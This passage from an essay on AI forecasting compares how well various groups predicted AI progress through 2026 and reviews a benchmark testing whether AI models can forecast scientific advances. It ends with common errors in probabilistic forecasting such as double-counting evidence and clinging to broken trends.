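Forecasters could instead give more weight to whichever group has been right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

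| What they forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

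Todd made some of the same mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two errors. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, steady progress multiplies the score, so a rise from 2% to 4% suggests that 10% will become 20%, not 12%.

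Not every forecast was too slow. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd suspects that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was too high.

Almost everyone was badly wrong about mathematics, the field that matters most for the question of missing insights. A median date of 2054 implies a yearly rate of about 2.3%, if the rate is constant, or a 4.5% chance by the end of 2026. Tetlock and Karger's median expert was more optimistic in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, but that is still only about 6% a year. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

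Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a survey about benchmarks at the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on most of the other tests but underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points. People who expected AGI soon did about as well as those who expected it late, so accuracy over one year may be little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust.

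*AI 2027*, on the other hand, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

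Superforecasters have now underestimated AI progress twice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament and found that participants had underestimated progress on three language-model benchmarks, the superforecasters most of all. It would be reasonable to move their AI forecasts somewhat earlier, but not to count each missed benchmark as a separate failure, because one fast trend raised most of the scores together. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would have ranked first on Todd's list. His results are therefore good evidence about which group understood the recent trend, but much weaker evidence about who can tell when a trend will end.

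### Whether AI can do the forecasting

Some AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters on general questions about world events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Scientific discoveries seem to be harder for them to forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether each advance would happen, by what mechanism, how the model itself would solve the problem, and when the result would become public.

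The best model tested, GPT-5.4, picked the right mechanism from four options 79% of the time on advances made after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 49% on predicting whether an advance would happen, and none of the six models scored above 53%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. When GPT-5.4 was asked to propose its own solutions, they were usually feasible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to what scientists did.

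The models predicted dates poorly, and mostly too late. GPT-5.4's predictions were 9.5 months late on average and fell within a year of the true date only 36% of the time. One question asked when researchers would find compounds that strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without increasing certain side effects. GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029, on the grounds that the breakthrough was specific and complex, but the result appeared in December 2025.

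Searching the web for material from before the cutoff improved the forecasts, but large errors remained. Skill at one kind of question did not carry over to another. LLaMA 3.3 was the worst of the six models at choosing mechanisms but the best at dates, with 75% of its answers within a year. It may have tended to name dates in the near future, which would help on a test made up of advances that had all happened by March 2026.

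That feature of the test also exaggerates how late the models' forecasts were. Suppose a model gives a range of one to ten years for some result, and its forecast is a date in the middle. The test includes the result if it arrives after one year, which makes the forecast look far too late, but leaves it out if it takes eight. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's dates would be too late on average in a sample chosen this way.

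The yes-or-no questions may be too fine-grained to measure forecasting well. Wu and colleagues made the false ones by altering details of real findings, so a model had to tell a true claim from a close imitation. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on advances from before its cutoff, some of which it had presumably read about. Newer models than these six could also do better. Still, picking a plausible mechanism from a list of four is very different from knowing whether and when it will work. Human experts can likewise list ideas that AGI might need without knowing whether or when those ideas will work.

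### Common errors and their signs

*Counting one piece of evidence twice* makes a forecast too confident. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and reads a report that is three times as likely to exist if AGI is near. She should update to 75%. If she then reads a second forecast that relies on the same report and updates threefold again, she reaches 90% without having learned anything new. This is a danger now because Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest influence on their November forecast, and many people have read both. A forecaster can look for this error by checking whether several of her estimates would change if one measurement turned out to be wrong. She can still use the same evidence for two different questions. For example, a trend in time horizons can affect both the weight on the compute branch and the dates within it.

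A model can also *cut off the tail*. The first section's threshold example, in which AGI is certain within six years, can't produce a forecast if AGI hasn't arrived by the seventh. Any forecast that reaches 0% or 100% on a particular date probably has this fault, and so does one that assigns almost no probability to an outcome that informed people take seriously. It can happen at the early end too, as when the AI Futures Model assigned so little probability to the speed-up that METR's figures later implied.

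Someone who holds the insight-dependent view may *redefine the missing insight after each success*. The list of things AI supposedly can't do changes every year, but the weight on "something is missing" stays the same. Later additions to the list can be fair. Ord, for instance, made his point about choosing questions before the autumn's proofs, so he can reasonably hold AI to that standard now. Forecasters can avoid redefining the insight to fit the results by writing down in advance what would change the weight. For example, a forecaster with 40% on the insight branch might decide that AI has a 40% chance of proving some famous conjecture within two years if nothing is missing, and 20% if something is. If the proof arrives, the insight branch must fall to 25%, even if the forecaster has since thought of a new shortcoming. People on the compute side can make a similar mistake by calling every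 new idea part of the trend once it has worked.

Finally, forecasters *keep using a trend after it has broken*. The usual sign is a series of results that fall outside the stated range on the same side. A result above an 80% range should occur about one time in ten, and three in a row about one time in a thousand if they are independent. Related benchmarks are not independent, so three misses in one month may amount to a single surprise. Declaring a break after one odd result is also an error. It is safer to keep both trends in the forecast and adjust their weights as results come in. A forecaster who starts with even odds on the old and new trends, then sees a result five times as likely under the new one, should put 83% on the new trend. Todd's early forecasts stayed about halfway between the two.
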